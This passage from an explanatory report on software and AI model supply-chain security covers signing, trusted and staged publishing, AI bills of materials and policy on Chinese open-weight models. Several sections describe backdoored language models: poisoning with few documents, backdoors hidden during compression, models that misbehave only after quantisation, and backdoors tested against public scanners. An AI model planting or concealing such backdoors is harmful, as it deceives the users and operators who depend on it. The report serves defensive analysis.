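4. Sigstore adds the fingerprint, certificate and signature to a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can quietly remove an entry.

A user's computer recalculates the fingerprint of the downloaded file, checks the signature and confirms that the log contains the entry. If someone altered the file on its way to the user, the check fails.

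The log helps detect when a thief has gotten into a publisher's account. The thief can produce a valid signature, but doing so leaves a public entry that the real publisher never made. This doesn't prevent the theft, but the publisher can raise the alarm if somebody is monitoring the log.

The time it takes to sign a model is not much of an obstacle. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 30-gigabyte version of Llama in about 1.5 seconds. Their largest model, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent calculating the fingerprint.

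A valid signature shows which account signed the file and that the file is unchanged, but not that the file is harmless. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with any email account, and a user would still have had to notice that the signer wasn't OpenAI. Jia Tan, who attacked xz Utils from inside the project, could have signed the backdoored releases as a legitimate maintainer.

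### Safer publishing on npm and PyPI

Many package takeovers start with a stolen password or token, so the registries have tried to make these less useful. Since January 2024, PyPI has required every user to log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. npm began requiring this of maintainers of its most popular packages in 2022. Phishers can trick people into giving away these codes too. After the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, announced plans for stronger two-factor login. According to RedMonk, an analyst firm, GitHub also planned to abolish an older kind of token and make publishing tokens expire sooner.

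*Trusted publishing* removes the need for a permanent token. The maintainer tells the registry which project and which automated build system may publish a package. Each time that system runs, it gets a short-lived credential. PyPI introduced this in April 2023, and npm made it generally available on July 31, 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

If Ultralytics had relied only on trusted publishing, the attacker would have had no old PyPI token to publish the last two malicious versions with. The first two would still have been published, because they came from the project's own build process.

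npm's trusted publishing also produces a signed build record automatically, and PyPI has accepted such records since November 2024. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a record in the common SLSA format can contain, including who ran the build, the instructions they used and the fingerprints of the package's dependencies. A user can follow the record back to the public source code. With a build record, the event-stream attacker would have had to put the malicious code in flatmap-stream's public source too.

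Adoption of trusted publishing is uneven. By April 2026, "a large majority" of npm's publishers could use it because npm supported their build systems, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026). But Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* found that about half of the 27 most-downloaded packages it checked in 2026 didn't use it. Although the sample is tiny, these are the packages an attacker would most like to take over.

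The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, explained some of the reluctance to adopt trusted publishing. Maintainers had to set up each package by hand, and some look after hundreds. They could also still publish with a token after switching, and an intruder who took over an account could turn trusted publishing off. The foundation called trusted publishing the future but said it wasn't ready for critical projects and wouldn't have prevented Shai-Hulud. GitHub has since added a setup command, which should save maintainers some of the work.

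In six minutes on May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. Every version had a valid build record, according to Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*. The records were presumably accurate, because the attacker had gained control of the project's real publishing process and used it to release the packages. The Red Hat packages that attackers hijacked three weeks later also used trusted publishing.

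npm's answer is *staged publishing*, which puts a person back into the process. The build system uploads a new version to a waiting area, and a maintainer has to pass a two-factor check to release it, as The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes. Since September 3, maintainers can approve a version only after npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

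Staged publishing should stop an intruder who controls the build system but not the maintainer's login. It would do little if the intruder has both, or if the maintainer approves releases without checking them. It also would not stop someone like right9ctrl, who had been given the publishing rights by event-stream's maintainer. npm uses staged publishing by default for trusted-publishing settings created after September 3 but left existing settings unchanged, so projects that adopted trusted publishing earlier have to turn on staged publishing themselves.

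### Signatures, badges and ingredient lists for models

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing models in any format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) was written by contributors from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer, the company that later found the fake Privacy Filter. The signature covers the fingerprints of the files in a model's folder, and publishers can sign with either Sigstore or their own long-term key.

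Nvidia signs the models in its own catalog this way. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signature on download is still a manual step, so the signature protects only users who take that step. Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks among the recurring patterns in code that uses models flagged by Protect AI, although developers who use those models may be less careful than others.

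A signature also protects only the files it covers. If a publisher signs the weights but not the settings or text templates that come with them, an attacker can change those without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent it, but the paper says that open model hubs rarely do this. A valid signature on the weights alone would have given no protection against the fake Privacy Filter's loader script.

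Hugging Face's badge for verified organizations applies to the account. It helps against impostors, but it also appears on anything a thief uploads from a verified account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the 2023 discovery of 1,681 exposed Hugging Face tokens, and some maintainers have access to hundreds of models. A signature tied to a separate login could reveal such a theft.

Pinning a model to an exact version works without the publisher's help. The version's identifier depends on the contents of the files, so the same identifier always refers to the same files.

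An *AI bill of materials* lists a system's components, including its models, data and software. In *What's in your AI?*, Friedman (2026) argues for such lists on the grounds that most organizations have little idea what their AI systems contain. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular model, a company with good lists can quickly identify which of its products use that model or one derived from it.

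Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the model they started from. Using these labels, Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that others had made by further training the flagged models. There are probably more, because uploaders can leave the label blank or fill it in falsely. The publisher of a trojaned model could also leave the poisoned component off the list of the model's components and sign the false list.

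### Why a model's history is hard to check

With ordinary software, anyone who has the source code can rebuild the program and compare the result with the published file, without having to trust the publisher. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that Debian's testers rebuild its packages under deliberately varied conditions, and more than 96% come out identical.

Nobody can do the same for a large language model. Repeating the training could cost millions of dollars, and small differences in the order in which thousands of chips add numbers usually produce slightly different weights. Developers also rarely publish all their training data, for commercial, legal or privacy reasons.

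Cryptographers have looked for ways to prove how a developer trained a model without repeating the training in full. Some methods require giving the verifier all the training data. Others keep the data secret, but Meiklejohn and colleagues say none of these has been practical for large models. They propose a more modest method. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the training data and can later prove whether a particular document was in it without revealing the rest.

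Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. If investigators discovered a set of poisoned web pages, a developer could use a published fingerprint of its training data to prove that none of those pages was in it. But a dishonest developer could publish the fingerprint of one dataset and train on another, so the method mainly helps honest developers who want to show that they avoided certain data.

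Several people have often changed a model by the time someone downloads it. One person may train it further on medical texts, another may merge it with a second model, and a third may compress the result. Some users also add small sets of weights while the model is running. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that ordinary software signing wasn't designed for this. The original developer's signature no longer matches after any of these changes, and each person who makes one can sign only their own version.

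Compression is the easiest of these steps to check, because it only rounds the weights and involves no training. Liu and Tsai studied the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 that contained a model file included enough detail about the process for someone else to recreate the file exactly.

Part of the reason is that GGUF has no place to record the computer and software settings used. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of the 198. The researchers then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories that described their inputs. They failed every time when they used only the published descriptions. When they added two missing details, a setting that affects rounding and a list of how strongly to compress each part of the model, seven of the eight recreated files matched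 the originals exactly on a standard PC processor.

This gap looks fixable. One setting in the compression software made the results match on all the computers the researchers tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it is off by default. Without exact matches, honest copies can differ slightly, and an attacker can hide a change among those differences. The researchers' statistical tests caught tampering when there was enough of it spread evenly across the weights, but missed a small, targeted edit.

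Signing the compressed file wouldn't solve this. The signature would show who compressed the model, but someone who added a backdoor during compression could still produce a valid signature. Recreating the file wouldn't expose a backdoor in the original weights either. Researchers have also made models that misbehave only once compressed, and compressing one would produce the misbehavior even if nobody tampered with the process.

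### Trusting a model by its country of origin

If users can't inspect a model thoroughly or check its history, they may rely on what they know about its developer. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation began that April.

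Its three examples were Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.

The report makes twelve recommendations. The main ones, as Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists them, are to:

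- build up American open-weight models
- set a standard for recording where models come from
- create an AI bill of materials
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The chairs mainly argue that waiting will be expensive. A House committee warned about the Chinese network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) expects AI models to be harder to remove, since people can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The committee also finds that Chinese models' behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

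That last point has some support. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, a flaw that takes an unusual test to notice. The best scanners for weight backdoors still miss some, and the undetectability theorem suggests that no scanner will find them all. When inspection is this weak, a developer's motives and the government it answers to are relevant evidence. But nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in any of these models, and CrowdStrike's results look more like a side effect of political training.

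Some of the report's other concerns have little to do with hidden behavior. It describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In that case the model did what the attacker wanted, and barring American contractors from using it would not stop criminals from doing so.

The case against relying on a model's country of origin is that it's a crude measure and easy to get wrong. Mada planted the same backdoor in models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, so a model from an American developer can be dangerous if a stranger altered it afterward. The fake Privacy Filter appeared to be American. A renamed Chinese model may escape a ban, which is presumably why the chairs want better records of where models come from. Those records would have to be much better than Hugging Face's are today.

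A model can also have mixed origins, which a label giving only the developer's country doesn't show. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of training their models on answers collected without permission from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

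A broad rule could also exclude useful models that pose little risk. In August, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a draft clause for federal purchases that could have excluded open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). All three companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Scanning could offset much of the added risk of a model from a distrusted country. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 1,000 models from that country has a backdoor, compared with one in 10,000 from a trusted country. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for those that produce a fixed response, a model from the distrusted country that passes the scan has about a one in 8,300 chance of containing one. That model would be nearly as safe as an unscanned model from the trusted country.

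Scanning a model from a distrusted country works only if the scanner can find the kind of backdoor that country would plant. A government could first test its backdoors against every public scanner, and a clean result would then mean very little. The argument for judging a model by its origin is therefore strongest for the targets a foreign state would care about most, such as power grids and military suppliers, and much weaker for a company that wants to summarize restaurant reviews.

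The chairs recommend systematic evaluation as well as bans, so they don't treat origin as a complete substitute for inspection. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories give similar advice without singling out a country. They recommend checking signatures and using reputable sources, but also inspecting models and testing them in isolation before use.

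### What a dishonest publisher stands to lose

The remedies on criminal forums worked best when sellers who cheated lost something. By that standard, most of the newer measures are weak against a publisher who is dishonest from the start.

| Measure | What a dishonest publisher loses if exposed |
|---|---|
| Signature from a free email account | The account |
| Verified organization | The badge and whatever reputation the organization has |
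| Deposit on a criminal forum | The deposit |
| Escrow on a criminal forum | The payment, if the buyer notices in time |

In the earlier illustration, a deposit of 500 raised an exposed seller's loss from about 22 to about 522. A signature tied to a free email account would leave the loss at about 22. The signature makes it easier to prove who published a backdoor, but this hardly matters to someone who can open another account the same afternoon.

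The same signature is a much stronger assurance when it comes from a large company. Nvidia couldn't plausibly deny having published a model it had signed unless it could show that someone had broken into its systems, and it could lose customers and face lawsuits over a deliberate backdoor. These risks deter a company less if a government orders it to plant the backdoor and protects it from the consequences. The House chairs distrust Chinese developers because of this kind of pressure.

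npm, PyPI and Hugging Face could in principle ask publishers for deposits too, but most publishers give their work away. Even $10 per package would have cost event-stream's original maintainer more than $4,500. A deposit also wouldn't deter an intruder, because the money at risk would belong to the maintainer whose account the intruder had stolen. Two-factor login and public signing logs are more useful there, since they make the theft itself harder to carry out or to hide.
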